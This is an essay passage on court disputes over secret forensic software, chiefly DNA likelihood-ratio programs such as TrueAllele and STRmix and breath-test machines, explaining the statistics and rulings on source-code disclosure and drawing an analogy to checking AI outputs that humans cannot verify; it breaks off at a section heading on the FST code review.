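# Court disputes over opaque forensic software and what they show about verifying superhuman AI outputs

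## DNA mixtures, breath tests and the meaning of a likelihood ratio

Two kinds of forensic software have caused most of the argument over whether judges and juries should trust a number that nobody in the courtroom can work out by hand. Probabilistic genotyping programs use a statistical model to calculate how well a person's DNA explains a sample that is faint or mixes several people's DNA. Breath-test machines estimate the alcohol in a driver's breath. Defendants have asked to read the source code, the human-written instructions that produce the number. The companies that own the code have often resisted, and judges have had to decide what other evidence of accuracy would be enough.

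People who work on AI safety face a larger version of this problem. People must now accept or reject AI-generated proofs, programs and designs that they could not have produced and cannot follow step by step. Crime laboratories and courts have dealt with roughly similar results for about two decades and have tried most of the obvious checks. What each check can find depends on what the forensic software computes.

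Three DNA programs recur in the American cases. Cybergenetics, a private company in Pittsburgh, runs TrueAllele. Two government-linked laboratories, one in New Zealand and one in South Australia, developed STRmix. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, prosecutors told the trial judge that 84 laboratories across the United States were using STRmix (Lemieux, 2025). New York City's medical examiner wrote the third, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and no longer uses it.

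### From cells to peaks

A forensic DNA test covers only a few thousand of the roughly three billion letters in the human genome. It examines about twenty places, or loci, where a short sequence repeats (a "short tandem repeat"). The number of repeats at each locus varies from person to person, and each version is called an allele. Everyone inherits one allele from each parent, so a person's genotype at a locus is a pair, such as 12 and 13 repeats, or 12 and 12.

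The laboratory copies these stretches of DNA millions of times, sorts the copies by length and plots them as a row of peaks. A peak's position shows which allele is present, and its height shows roughly how much of it there was. One person's DNA gives one or two peaks at a locus, and an analyst can compare them with a suspect's by eye.

A sample from two people is harder to interpret. *Reference Guide on Human DNA Identification Evidence* (Kaye, 2025), a chapter of the manual that American federal judges use, describes a sample with equal amounts of DNA from two people and four equal peaks, for alleles A, B, C and D. The first person could be AB and the second CD, or the first AC and the second BD, and so on through six possible arrangements, and nothing in the chart favours any of them. The analyst can separate the two profiles only if one person left far more DNA than the other, because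 the tall peaks then belong to that person.

Faint samples add errors of their own. In the 1990s a test needed a sample of thousands of cells, such as a visible bloodstain. Laboratories now get profiles from the few skin cells that someone leaves on a door handle or a gun. With so little material, chance determines which molecules get copied, and a contributor's allele may leave no peak, which forensic scientists call drop-out. Drop-in is a stray peak from a source unrelated to the sample, such as laboratory plasticware. *The impact of parameter variation in the quantification of forensic genetic evidence* explains that laboratories estimate how often drop-in occurs by running the whole process with no biological material in the tube and counting the peaks that appear. The copying also sometimes slips and produces a small false peak, called stutter, usually one repeat away from a real one.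 Stutter can look exactly like an allele from someone who contributed very little DNA.

Before the new software, analysts handled all this with yes-or-no decisions, counting a peak above a set height as an allele and ignoring any peak below it. Bode Technology, the private laboratory that ran STRmix in the Caneiro case, sets that height at 125 units of fluorescence, so it would count a peak of 126 but ignore one of 124. This works tolerably for strong samples but discards evidence from weak ones, and a single missing allele can wrongly rule a person out. According to Lemieux, when two people contributed equally to a mixture, an analyst usually cannot assign the alleles and reports the sample as not suitable for comparison, and manual methods can do little with anything more complicated than a simple two-person mixture. Kaye reports that Peter Gill, a pioneer of DNA typing, advised against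 interpreting mixtures unless necessary.

### The likelihood ratio

Probabilistic genotyping programs report a likelihood ratio instead of a "match" or "no match". This is the probability of the evidence if the person contributed to the sample, divided by its probability if an unknown person did instead. A ratio above 1 supports the claim that the person contributed, a ratio below 1 supports the alternative, and a ratio of exactly 1 supports neither.

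In a simple example, a mixture shows alleles A, B, C and D at one locus. The victim is AB, and everyone agrees the mixture contains the victim's DNA. The suspect is CD. Alleles C and D each make up a tenth of the population's alleles at this locus. We assume for now that no alleles go missing and no stray ones appear.

If the suspect is the other contributor, the four peaks are certain, so the top of the fraction is 1. If an unknown person is the other contributor, that person must also be CD. The chance of inheriting C from the mother and D from the father is 0.1 × 0.1, and the reverse is equally likely, so the chance of being CD is 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.02, or 50.

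A likelihood ratio of 50 at one locus is modest, but the loci used in forensic tests are close to independent, so their ratios multiply. Ten loci like this one give 50 to the tenth power, about 10^17. Likelihood ratios in the trillions and beyond come from this multiplication.

The likelihood ratio depends heavily on what the analyst assumes. Suppose the analyst cannot assume that the victim's DNA is in the sample, and that alleles A and B also have a frequency of a tenth each. The comparison is now between "the suspect and an unknown person" and "two unknown people", and the calculation must include all six ways of dividing the four alleles between two people. The ratio for the same four peaks drops from 50 to about 8.3. *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, a 2024 review from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement laboratory, reprints a more realistic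 example. The same data from two loci give a ratio of 4,143 when the analyst assumes the victim's DNA is present, and 8 when the alternative source is the suspect's brother. Neither figure is a mistake, because each comes from comparing a different pair of hypotheses.

NIST concludes that "there is no single, true likelihood ratio" for any given sample. Whether a person left DNA on the gun is a matter of fact, but the ratio is a judgement about how strongly the peaks bear on that fact, given a model and a pair of hypotheses. Nobody can later look up a correct value and find that the ratio should have been 9 trillion instead of 11 trillion.

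### When an allele is missing

Suppose the sample is faint and the chart shows only A, B and C. The victim is still AB and the suspect still CD. The old yes-or-no approach excludes the suspect because his D is missing. A probabilistic program accounts for the probability that D was present but dropped out.

Suppose we assume that each of the second contributor's alleles has a 20% chance of not showing up, and that there are no stray peaks. If the suspect contributed, the probability that C showed up and D didn't is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If an unknown person contributed, the program sums over every genotype that person might have had, weighting each by how well it explains the peaks. If A, B and C each have a frequency of 0.1, the sum looks like this.

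| Unknown person's genotype | Share of population | Chance of giving these peaks | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC (A hides under the victim's peak) | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.0160 |
| BC (B hides under the victim's peak) | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.0160 |
| CC (at least one copy shows) | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.0096 |
| C and any other allele, which vanished | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.0224 |
| Total | | | 0.0640 |

The ratio is 0.16/0.064, or 2.5, so the evidence still weakly supports the claim that the suspect contributed DNA. If the drop-out chance is 2% instead of 20%, the ratio falls to about 0.4, which counts against that claim. The peaks are the same in both cases. Only the model's drop-out chance differs, and laboratories estimate it from experiments on samples with known alleles. A juror who hears only the final ratio cannot tell how much it depends on that estimate.

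FST worked roughly this way. It weighed the chances of drop-out and drop-in but did not model the heights of the peaks. TrueAllele and STRmix belong to a later, "continuous" generation that does, which uses more of the evidence but makes the calculation far larger. With ten possible alleles at a locus there are 55 possible genotypes, and four contributors can combine them in more than nine million ways at that locus alone. How well each combination fits also depends on quantities that nobody measured directly, such as how much DNA each person left and how badly it had decayed. *TrueAllele Casework on Virginia DNA Mixture Evidence* (Perlin et al., 2014) puts the number of variables in TrueAllele's model in the hundreds and explains that no computer can solve it by trying every possibility.

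So the programs sample. The technique has the name Markov chain Monte Carlo, and it amounts to a random walk through the possible explanations:

1. The program starts from an arbitrary guess about the contributors' genotypes and about quantities like the amount of DNA.
2. It makes a small random change to the guess and calculates how well the new version predicts the observed peaks.
3. If the new version predicts them better, the program moves there. If it predicts them worse, the program sometimes moves there anyway, which helps it avoid getting stuck.
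4. It repeats this a great many times and counts how long it spends at each set of genotypes.

The walk spends more time on explanations that fit well, and the share of time it spends on each one serves the same purpose as the third column in the table above. STRmix starts counting only after it has accepted 100,000 steps, so that the arbitrary starting point has little influence on the result.

Kaye compares the process to trying to climb the highest mountain in a region with no visibility, by taking steps that mostly lead upwards. The climber may end up on a lower summit and not know it. Because the steps are random, two runs on the same data rarely agree exactly. When Perlin and colleagues ran TrueAllele twice on 101 matching genotypes, the paired ratios typically differed by a factor of about two, which hardly matters for a ratio in the trillions but matters more for a ratio of 3.

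### Why the ratio is not the probability of guilt

A likelihood ratio of a million does not mean that the odds are a million to one that the suspect's DNA is in the sample. To get those odds one needs a starting point, the odds before anyone saw the DNA result. The rule is short:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

In *United States v. Jones*, a federal case that Kaye cites, FST produced a likelihood ratio of 1,340. If the other evidence in such a case were thin, and the suspect were no more likely to be the contributor than any of 10,000 other people, the prior odds would be 1 to 10,000. The posterior odds would then be 0.134, which is a probability of about 12% that he contributed. If a witness and a phone record already made it as likely as not that he contributed, the same ratio would raise the probability above 99.9%. The DNA evidence is identical in both cases, and the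 program's calculation does not include the other evidence.

Describing a likelihood ratio in words does not settle how strong the evidence is, because the label depends on the scale used. In Jones, the ratio of 1,340 came with the label "very strong support", but it would be only "moderate support" on the verbal scale that the US Department of Justice adopted in 2018.

People often confuse the probability of the evidence if a person contributed DNA with the probability that the person contributed, given the evidence. Lawyers call this the prosecutor's fallacy. NIST illustrates it with the example that a cow has four legs, but an animal with four legs need not be a cow. New Jersey's Appellate Division made the same mistake in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), an influential ruling on access to TrueAllele's code, when it described the likelihood ratio as comparing the probability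 that a given individual was a contributor with the probability that someone else was. Lemieux quoted that sentence four years later, although his opinion also correctly explains that a ratio is incomplete without a prior probability.

When the likelihood ratio is enormous, the prior hardly matters. With a ratio of 10^17, even a suspect picked at random from everyone on Earth would face posterior odds of more than ten million to one of being a contributor. But a ratio this large isn't a useful guide to the chance of error, because somebody may have switched two tubes or the model may not suit the sample, and either is far more likely than one in 10^17. A true contributor may also be innocent, since people shed DNA constantly and it travels from one surface to another.

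### How a breath-test machine gets its number

Breath machines are much simpler. The driver blows through a heated tube into a small chamber, where a lamp at one end shines infrared light through the breath to a detector at the other. Alcohol absorbs infrared light at particular wavelengths, so the more alcohol there is, the less light reaches the detector. The relation is exponential. If I₀ is the light that gets through clean air and I is the light that gets through the breath, the alcohol concentration is ln(I₀/I) divided by a constant, which technicians set by feeding the machine a gas with a known alcohol concentration.

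American drink-driving laws usually express breath-test results in grams of alcohol per 210 litres of breath. The 210 comes from an assumption that a given volume of blood holds as much alcohol as 2,100 times that volume of breath. The actual ratio varies between people, which is one reason many laws now define the offence by the breath figure.

A breath-testing machine's software processes the detector's readings in several steps before printing a result. Air from the mouth and throat carries less alcohol than air from deep in the lungs, so the program needs rules for when a breath has gone on long enough and when the reading has levelled off. It subtracts the reading for room air and averages a stream of noisy measurements. It compares wavelengths to detect other substances, such as acetone, that absorb similar light. It then checks that two breaths agree closely enough and rounds the answer.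 Some machines, including the Alcotest 7110 that New Jersey's police used, take a second reading from a fuel cell, where alcohol reacts to produce a small electric current, and the software has to reconcile the two readings. The mathematics is fairly simple, but a driver close to the legal limit can test above or below it depending on how a programmer wrote the averaging or the rounding.

### Three kinds of opacity

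People who call these systems "black boxes" may mean any of three things, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle to checking forensic software. Cybergenetics treats TrueAllele's source code as a trade secret, and the maker of the Alcotest did the same with its code until a court ordered disclosure. The usual legal remedy is a protective order, a court order that lets named people see secret material and limits what they may say about it. Its terms can determine whether the access is useful. In Pickett, Cybergenetics first offered to let a defence expert inspect the code while supervised and filmed, taking only handwritten notes, with an automatic $1,000,000 penalty for any breach. The defence proposed a stand-alone computer, permission to use software and copy relevant lines into a report, sealed court filings, and a ban on experts with ties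 to competitors.

The length of the code is a separate obstacle that remains after disclosure. TrueAllele's founder, Mark Perlin, told the court in Pickett that the program has about 170,000 lines and that a person reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to read it. He offered this as a reason against reviewing the code, and a defence expert would reply that reviewers focus on the parts that matter. But even someone who understood every line could not retrace a particular result by hand, because the program reaches it through a random walk of hundreds of thousands of steps. A breath machine's arithmetic is short enough that an engineer with the code and the raw readings could redo it in an afternoon.

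In a real case, nobody knows who touched the gun, so there is no known answer to check the program's result against. An error could go unnoticed even if the program had only ten lines of code and all of them were published. Breath tests have a milder form of this problem. The breath is gone within seconds, but a prompt blood sample can be tested to check the result.

Some developers of large AI models publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a model behaves, and others keep them private. Even when the weights are published, their length is a worse problem for reviewers than the length of the DNA programs. STRmix follows equations that people wrote, with named quantities such as the amount of DNA each contributor left. Training sets an AI model's weights, and nobody wrote down what each one is for, so a reader who had all of them still could not follow the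 reasoning behind an answer. Whether the answer itself can be checked depends on the question. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, but there is no such test for a forecast, or for a judgement that a large program is free of hidden flaws, at the time someone has to rely on it.

### What a judge has to decide

Two software engineering terms, verification and validation, recur in the court cases, and lawyers on both sides confuse them. Verification means checking that a program meets its specification, the written statement of what it is supposed to do. Validation, for an engineer, means checking that the product meets its users' needs. Forensic scientists use "validation" more narrowly to mean testing a method on known samples to learn how accurate it is and where it stops working.

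A program can pass either check and fail the other. If the specification sets drop-out at 2% and the code applies that rate correctly, the program passes verification but will still mislead on faint samples like the one above, where a fifth of the alleles drop out. Only tests on known samples would reveal the problem. Conversely, a program may do well on hundreds of test mixtures and still contain a coding error that takes effect only with a rare combination of inputs that no tester tried.

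American judges decide whether a program's evidence is admissible, meaning reliable enough for a jury to hear, without having to settle whether the program is right. They use one of two tests. Under *Frye v. United States* (1923), a judge admits a new scientific method if it is generally accepted in its field. The ruling then depends heavily on which field the judge considers relevant, since geneticists may accept a program that no outside software engineer has examined. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), which governs the federal courts, the judge examines the method directly, weighing factors including whether it can be tested, its error rate, whether other scientists have reviewed it, whether standards control its use, and whether it is generally accepted. States choose their own test. New Jersey applied *Frye* when it decided *Pickett*, then moved to a version of *Daubert*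 for criminal cases in 2023.

Courts can reach different conclusions about the same program. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld the admission of the FST result in Jones, finding that the trial judge had not abused their discretion. Two years later a New Jersey appeals court, applying Frye, held that scientists did not generally accept FST.

Neither test requires the answer to be correct. In federal court, the party offering the evidence only has to show that the method is more likely than not reliable. Bove (2026) upheld the use of TrueAllele in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* and wrote, "The expert does not have to be right." Whether the answer is correct is left to cross-examination, where a defence lawyer has to find the weak point in a calculation that neither the lawyer nor the witness can carry out.

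## Court rulings on whether the code must be shown

Defence lawyers have asked American judges for TrueAllele's source code for well over a decade, and judges have usually refused. Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele Source Code* lists 24 state prosecutions in which the question came up, most recently a February 2026 refusal in Georgia. Judges ordered disclosure in three of the 24, and an appeals court reversed one of those orders. Cybergenetics is a party to the dispute, and its list leaves out federal cases, where at least one judge also ordered disclosure. But New Jersey's Appellate Division, which disagreed with the refusals, counted eighteen itself in 2021.

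Judges who refused to order disclosure of the code mostly relied instead on tests of the program on known samples, together with the chance to question its developer in person.

### The refusals

Pennsylvania's Superior Court was the first appeals court to consider whether the code must be shown, in *Commonwealth v. Foley* (2012). Mark Perlin had put the chance of a coincidental DNA match at 1 in 189 billion, while other experts in the case gave 1 in 13,000 and 1 in 23 million. The judges upheld the use of Perlin's figure. They reasoned that scientists can check whether a computerised process is reliable even if the public cannot see its code, and that Cybergenetics could not market TrueAllele if it were available for free. They also cited peer-reviewed studies. Nine years later, the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, re-examined *Foley* and found that only two validation studies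 had existed in 2012. Perlin was an author of both, a fact the Pennsylvania judges had not mentioned.

Defendants usually ask for an expert to read the code under a protective order, which can be done without giving the program away. Still, the commercial worry is real. Perlin told a California court that Cybergenetics had spent millions of dollars over 20 years on TrueAllele, that laboratories paid a base licence fee of $60,000, and that anyone with the source code could easily copy the program. If companies can't protect such work, they may not do it, and some defendants would lose evidence that helps them. In 2020 Georgia's Supreme Court granted a new trial to a man named Gates, decades after his murder conviction. TrueAllele had excluded him as a source of the DNA on a belt and necktie used to bind the victim, a mixture the state laboratory had been unable to interpret.

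In the California case, police arrested Martell Chubbs in 2012 for the 1977 murder of a 17-year-old in Long Beach. His lawyer said DNA was the only evidence against him. A private laboratory had calculated that about one in 10,000 African Americans would share the main male profile. TrueAllele's likelihood ratio was 1.62 quintillion, a result more than a hundred trillion times stronger. A program that uses more of the data should often give a stronger result, but the defence wanted to know why the difference was so large.

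The trial judge ordered Perlin to produce the code. Perlin brought an encrypted copy to court in August 2014, but the prosecution refused to hand it over, and the judge excluded the TrueAllele result. Willhite (2015), in *People v. Superior Court of Los Angeles County (Chubbs)*, overturned the disclosure order. Willhite held that under California law, a defendant who wants a trade secret must make a specific showing that it is relevant and necessary to the defence before the court considers a protective order. The defence expert, Allan Jamieson, had called the code "the only satisfactory and professionally recommended way" to assess the analysis, but he had not explained what he would do with it.

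Willhite objected that Jamieson had not described how a code review works or what kinds of fault it looks for, which Jamieson could have done without reading any of TrueAllele's code. That is a narrower objection than requiring him to say what the secret code would reveal before he had seen it, which seems circular. Six years later a defence expert in New Jersey did describe the review process and the faults it looks for, and the defendant won.

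In *State v. Simmer* (2019), Nebraska's Supreme Court considered the software engineers' argument and was not persuaded by it. *Brief and Appendix on Behalf of the Attorney General Amicus Curiae*, Schwartz's 2021 filing for New Jersey's attorney general, sets out the court's reasons. Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer who testifies for defendants, had said that TrueAllele had achieved only the "illusion of validation", because nobody had confirmed that the code does what Perlin says it does. The judges replied that Perlin had taken no part in ten of the validation studies, and that on the others his co-authors had staked their reputations too. They accepted that a code review "might also have confirmed" the program's reliability, but they had to decide only whether the trial judge had acted within the discretion the law allows. Many rulings on forensic software are of this kind, so a list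 of court wins is weaker evidence for the software than it appears.

New York's highest court reached a similar result in *People v. Wakefield* (2022), which Bove later cited both for refusing the code and for the general acceptance of TrueAllele. In 2019, a lower appeals court had considered Wakefield's argument that his constitutional right to confront the witnesses against him covered the program. The court agreed that TrueAllele's output counted as testimony, but held that the witness was Perlin and that his availability for questioning was enough.

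### The orders to disclose

The prosecution in *State v. Pickett* had an unusually strong case. In April 2017, two police officers in Jersey City watched two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl, and arrested them a few blocks away. TrueAllele linked Corey Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask found along his escape route, and did not identify the other man as a contributor to any sample. No New Jersey court had ruled on the program before, so the judge held a hearing. Perlin testified for two days, and before cross-examining him the defence asked for the program's source code, the records of its development and testing, and the logs of known bugs.

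The Appellate Division held that a defendant can get this material, under a protective order, after showing a particular need for it. A trial judge should consider:

1. whether there is a rational basis for ordering disclosure, including how far expert testimony supports the request;
2. how specific the request is;
3. what means there are of protecting the company's intellectual property;
4. anything else that is particular to the case.

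Pickett satisfied all four. Adams had submitted a 24-page declaration explaining what a review involves and why he needed to run the code as well as look at it. The judges also drew on a 2016 report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of scientists who advised the White House. The council had said that independent researchers should check whether a program's method is valid and whether the software carries it out correctly. The prosecutor eventually conceded that nobody outside the company had examined TrueAllele's code.

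On trade secrets, the judges looked at how courts treat companies that sue each other over patents. The federal court for Northern California, which hears some of the most valuable patent cases in the world, has a model protective order that lets a rival's experts print parts of the code and includes no automatic fine. In *Pickett*, the prosecution wanted the defence to accept the million-dollar penalty and buy $3 million of liability insurance. The comparison with patent cases seems to me the strongest part of the ruling, because it shows that secrecy can justify conditions on access but is a weak reason to refuse it.

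The judges' use of the fourth factor is less convincing. They reasoned that because a likelihood ratio has no true value to compare it with, examining the code is the "closest substitute". But reading the code doesn't supply a true value either, and code can correctly apply a drop-out rate that is wrong for the sample.

Three weeks later, in *United States v. Lafon Ellis* (2021), Judge Donetta Ambrose of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania followed *Pickett* and refused to quash a defence subpoena for TrueAllele's code. She called the DNA evidence central to the case, quoted *Pickett* on fairness, and told the two sides to agree on a protective order. Her three-page order adds little reasoning of its own. A Virginia trial court had also ordered the code to be produced before either ruling, in a case where, according to Cybergenetics, nobody filed a motion to quash.

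Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021) reports that on 16 February 2021 the New Jersey prosecutors asked the Appellate Division to reconsider. The trial court issued a protective order on 1 March, and the Appellate Division refused the prosecutors' request the next day. On 4 March the state's Supreme Court put the matter on hold so that the prosecutors could seek permission to appeal, which they did on 22 March. Cybergenetics' record of the case ends there and does not mention a code review or any findings. The ruling evidently survived, since Lemieux still quoted it as authority in 2025. Its most visible effect has been on other judges, such as Ambrose, and it is hard to identify anything that anyone learned about TrueAllele's code from the case itself.

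### *United States v. Anderson*

On 26 March 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, gave the fullest recent defence of withholding the code. Pennsylvania police had searched a bedroom and found a gun in a bag, along with two loaded magazines and Hunter Anderson's identity card. Anderson, who was in the room, was on parole and could not legally have a gun, so the case depended on whether he possessed this one.

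The state police laboratory swabbed the gun and found DNA from several people, but could not say with scientific certainty whether Anderson was among them. The police then sent the data to Cybergenetics, and TrueAllele gave a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion. Anderson asked the trial judge to exclude the result. Perlin testified for the government at a two-day hearing, and two experts testified for the defence. The judge refused to exclude the result. Anderson pleaded guilty, kept the right to appeal the DNA ruling, and received 78 months in prison.

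Bove, writing for three judges, focused on whether TrueAllele can be tested, which laboratories can do using known samples. Under the Third Circuit's earlier decisions, a method can satisfy this factor without having undergone any specific test, as long as somebody could test it objectively. The government had offered the defence a computer running TrueAllele, the profiles from the gun and from Anderson, and about 27,000 other profiles from a university laboratory. The defence also had the published algorithm and a log of code changes, including bug fixes. Bove doesn't mention the defence running any tests with these materials.

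The government also had evidence of actual testing. It listed 42 validation studies, eight of them peer-reviewed, and Cybergenetics had compared its result with those of five other programs. Perlin had helped write seven of the eight peer-reviewed studies, but Bove thought a jury could weigh his involvement and that the anonymous reviewers mattered more.

The defence argued that it needed to see the code because software typically contains six errors per thousand lines, according to one of its experts. That would mean about a thousand errors in a program of 170,000 lines. But most errors in most programs are harmless, and Bove wanted evidence that one of them could have changed this result. The same expert had already seen TrueAllele's code as a reviewer in *Ellis*, under restrictions he disliked, but he named no specific fault at Anderson's hearing. Anderson's lawyers also hadn't asked the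 *Ellis* court to relax its protective order so that he could speak more freely. The court in Anderson's case therefore refused to allow "a fishing expedition through TrueAllele's source code".

Bove took the fairness argument seriously but thought it fell under other rules, which already require prosecutors to hand over information that helps the defence. "Daubert is not a criminal discovery device," Bove wrote. But the main rules Bove lists cover what the prosecution team possesses. Cybergenetics is a private company, and in *Chubbs* it refused to give its code even to the prosecutors who had hired it. Those rules don't clearly cover the code unless a judge treats the company as part of the prosecution or enforces a subpoena, as Ambrose did.

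The judges also had to decide which experts' acceptance of the software counts. Anderson's experts said that computer scientists and software engineers had not generally accepted TrueAllele. Bove held that the relevant field is forensic DNA identification, and worried that if every science that uses software had to satisfy software engineers, there would be no obvious place to stop. The *Pickett* judges had treated computer science as one of the program's relevant fields. This choice explains much of the disagreement between the two courts.

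Bove mistakenly wrote that "a positive likelihood ratio" supports the hypothesis that the target's DNA is present. A likelihood ratio is never negative, and it supports that hypothesis only when it is above 1. The phrase may have come from the ratio's base-10 logarithm, which is negative for ratios below 1 and positive for ratios above 1 (about 13 for a ratio of 11.5 trillion). The mistake makes no difference to Anderson, whose ratio was far above 1, but it would matter for someone whose ratio was 0.4, which is positive but counts against the hypothesis.

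Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable* called the decision "a model Daubert ruling". McConnell (2026), on the Drug & Device Law blog, found it mostly sound and was happy to see Anderson stay in prison, but hesitated over the code. The defence had the algorithm, but that doesn't show whether the code implements it correctly.

### Whether testing makes reading the code unnecessary

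Prosecutors and developers have a good argument that testing suffices without a review of the code. A test on a known sample runs the whole program at once, so it can expose faults that no reader would think to look for. According to Schwartz, STRmix's developers had found fourteen coding faults by 2021, eleven by calculating intermediate results a second way and three by investigating odd results in use. Outside experts had inspected the code three times while at least some of those faults were present, and found no fault that affected the program's performance. STRmix (2021) published a four-page correction after *Pickett* because the judges had credited code review with discoveries that came from testing.

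On this evidence, someone who reads 170,000 lines of code with no idea where to look will probably not find much. Adams, though, had asked to run the code, and to have the bug reports and design documents so that he could work out which parts to test. Schwartz also quotes an article saying that faults in forensic software come to light when a test shows unusual behaviour and somebody then finds the cause in the relevant part of the code. The people who did this for STRmix had the code, whereas a defence expert who gets a strange answer from TrueAllele has to ask Cybergenetics what happened.

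Testing can also miss faults. Upturn, a non-profit that studies technology and justice, told the *Pickett* court that the version of TrueAllele used in the case was newer than every validation study the prosecution had cited. Any change to a program can introduce a new fault. Two computer scientists, Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, added that correct results on a study's samples don't rule out wrong results on samples unlike them.

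Testing also takes a long time. In the Caneiro case, prosecutors told Lemieux that the defence expert Keith Inman could not come close to finishing an assessment of one police laboratory's validation data, and that he expected a second laboratory's data to take him another six to eight months. They rightly took this as proof of how thoroughly laboratories test STRmix, but it also suggests that very few defendants could use the same opportunity before trial. The prosecutors fairly answered complaints that developers and police laboratories run most of the studies by saying that nobody else had volunteered to do the work.

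I think *Anderson* is weakest where it relies on testability alone. Being testable separates a method from mere assertion, but an inaccurate program can be tested as easily as an accurate one. The support for TrueAllele comes from the tests that people have carried out, and it applies to the kinds of sample and the versions of the program that those tests covered.

### What a long list of admissions proves

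Perlin testified in *Anderson* that courts had admitted TrueAllele in 37 American cases, and Bove counted this towards general acceptance. The *Pickett* judges had called a similar list "an authority 'house of cards'". The *Foley* court relied on two studies by the program's developer, later courts relied on *Foley*, and none of these courts asked whether the code carried out the method correctly. Willhite, for example, noted that *Foley* was not binding in California but adopted its conclusion.

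New Jersey's old *Frye* test encouraged this. The state's judges accepted expert testimony, scientific writing or judicial opinions as evidence that scientists generally accept a method. Each ruling that admitted a method therefore became evidence for admitting it again, even when the same witness had presented the same studies both times. Twenty such rulings are much weaker evidence than twenty independent checks.

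Schwartz called the criticism unfair. She argued that judges in other states had held hearings and listened to defence experts, often Adams himself, before deciding that they didn't need the code. Cybergenetics' list mostly supports her. Experts testified in 15 of the 24 cases, but the list shows no hearing with expert testimony in any of the three cases where a judge ordered disclosure. Three cases are too few to prove anything, but the argument for access may be more convincing in writing than after experts are questioned. Defendants have also relied on TrueAllele when it helped them, and Schwartz thought it strange that its reliability was doubted only when the state wanted to use it.

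Courts have since become more willing to re-examine forensic methods that earlier rulings accepted. In 2020, New York's highest court held that judges had been wrong to rely on earlier rulings when admitting FST results, and should have asked whether scientists with no professional stake in the program supported it. In 2026, New Jersey's Supreme Court considered fingerprint evidence. *NJ Fingerprint Ruling Shows Forensic Reliability Isn't Static*, by Pease, Strauss and Goff, explains that the trial judge had admitted the evidence without a hearing and that an appeals court reversed that decision in 2025. Criminal Legal News' *New Jersey Supreme Court Orders Plenary Hearing Before Special Adjudicator* reports that the Supreme Court agreed that a hearing was necessary. The trial judge had a duty to examine reliability even though courts had accepted fingerprints for a century. New Jersey judges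 must now look at how researchers validated a method and how accurate it is in practice.

A judge in New Jersey can no longer decide whether fingerprint evidence or TrueAllele is reliable by counting earlier cases, though this doesn't mean that either is unreliable. *Anderson* mostly meets that standard, since the trial judge held a real hearing and treated the 37 admissions as one factor among several.

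### Cross-examination

Judges who admit a disputed program often add that the defence can attack it at trial. Bove said this about Perlin's authorship of the studies, his claims to have complied with professional standards, and alleged flaws in TrueAllele generally. But Anderson pleaded guilty, so he never had that trial. *Ellis*, where the defence did get to see code, also ended in a guilty plea, as most American prosecutions do. A defendant who hears that the jury will learn of a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion has a strong reason to accept a plea deal, and then no witness is cross-examined about the program at trial.

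Some defendants do go to trial, but their lawyers can only ask about what they know. At Anderson's hearing, defence counsel suggested to Perlin that a coding error could affect a likelihood ratio. Perlin answered that this was "hypothetically possible" but that extensive testing had produced nothing like it. Without the code, or a test result that looked wrong, counsel had no obvious next question. The *Pickett* judges raised a similar worry when they quoted research on "programmer blindness", the tendency of programmers to miss mistakes in their own work, which means Perlin could answer honestly and still be unaware of a fault.

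Willhite held that the right to confront witnesses applies at trial and does not entitle a defendant to privileged material beforehand. A defendant who is denied that material before trial therefore has to decide whether to plead guilty without knowing what cross-examination could uncover.

Cross-examination works better on people, as an example from the defence side shows. The *Pickett* judges quoted Adams as having found issues in STRmix's code that "negatively affected the functioning of the software". According to Schwartz, Adams never said this. He had testified in an earlier case in Washington state that the code taught him important things about how STRmix works, and the judge in that case used the stronger wording in written reasons. Under questioning there, Adams also admitted to having no background in statistics, mathematics or biology. Nobody questioned him in *Pickett*, where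 the judges decided on written declarations.

### Rules for machine evidence

American judges have made these decisions with rules written for human experts. In 2025, the committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence proposed Rule 707. It would cover machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness, if the same evidence from a person would fall under Rule 702, the ordinary rule for experts. As under Rule 702, the judge could admit the output only if it would help the jury, was based on sufficient facts or data, came from reliable methods, and reflected a reliable application of those methods to the case. The proposal exempts the output of basic scientific instruments.

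Proposed Rule 707 is meant to stop lawyers from avoiding the test for experts by presenting a computer's conclusion without calling an expert. It would have changed nothing in the cases above, because Perlin or another analyst presented the result, so Rule 702 or its state equivalent already applied. It also wouldn't require anyone to disclose source code. The rule would matter more for an AI system whose operator can present its answer but can't explain it. The exemption for basic instruments could cause disputes, since a breath-test machine looks like a basic instrument but contains a lot of software. In June 2026 the proposal went back for further study, so Rule 702 remains the federal test.

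In England and Wales, by contrast, courts presume that a computer was working unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Until 1999, a statute required anyone who offered a computer record in a criminal case to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed it, partly because the requirement had become impractical as computer use spread, and courts returned to the older presumption. A defendant therefore has to find some sign of a fault first, usually in a system that belongs to someone else. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of the people who ran its branches based on shortfalls reported by its Horizon accounting software, which turned out to have serious faults. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption, with submissions open until April.

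In principle, an American defendant is much better off than an English one, because the prosecution has to establish the software's reliability before the jury hears the result. In *Anderson* the prosecution did so with studies and a hearing, far more than English law requires. But Anderson then had to find a specific fault without being able to see the code, much like a branch manager accused on Horizon evidence.

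## What source-code reviews of DNA software found

Defense experts have read code from all three DNA programs. The review of New York's FST found a calculation step that the city laboratory had not disclosed. No reviewer of TrueAllele or STRmix has publicly identified a fault that changed a result. But the reviewers in the two best-documented cases never ran the code step by step, and court orders limited what some of them could say.

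### The undisclosed step in FST

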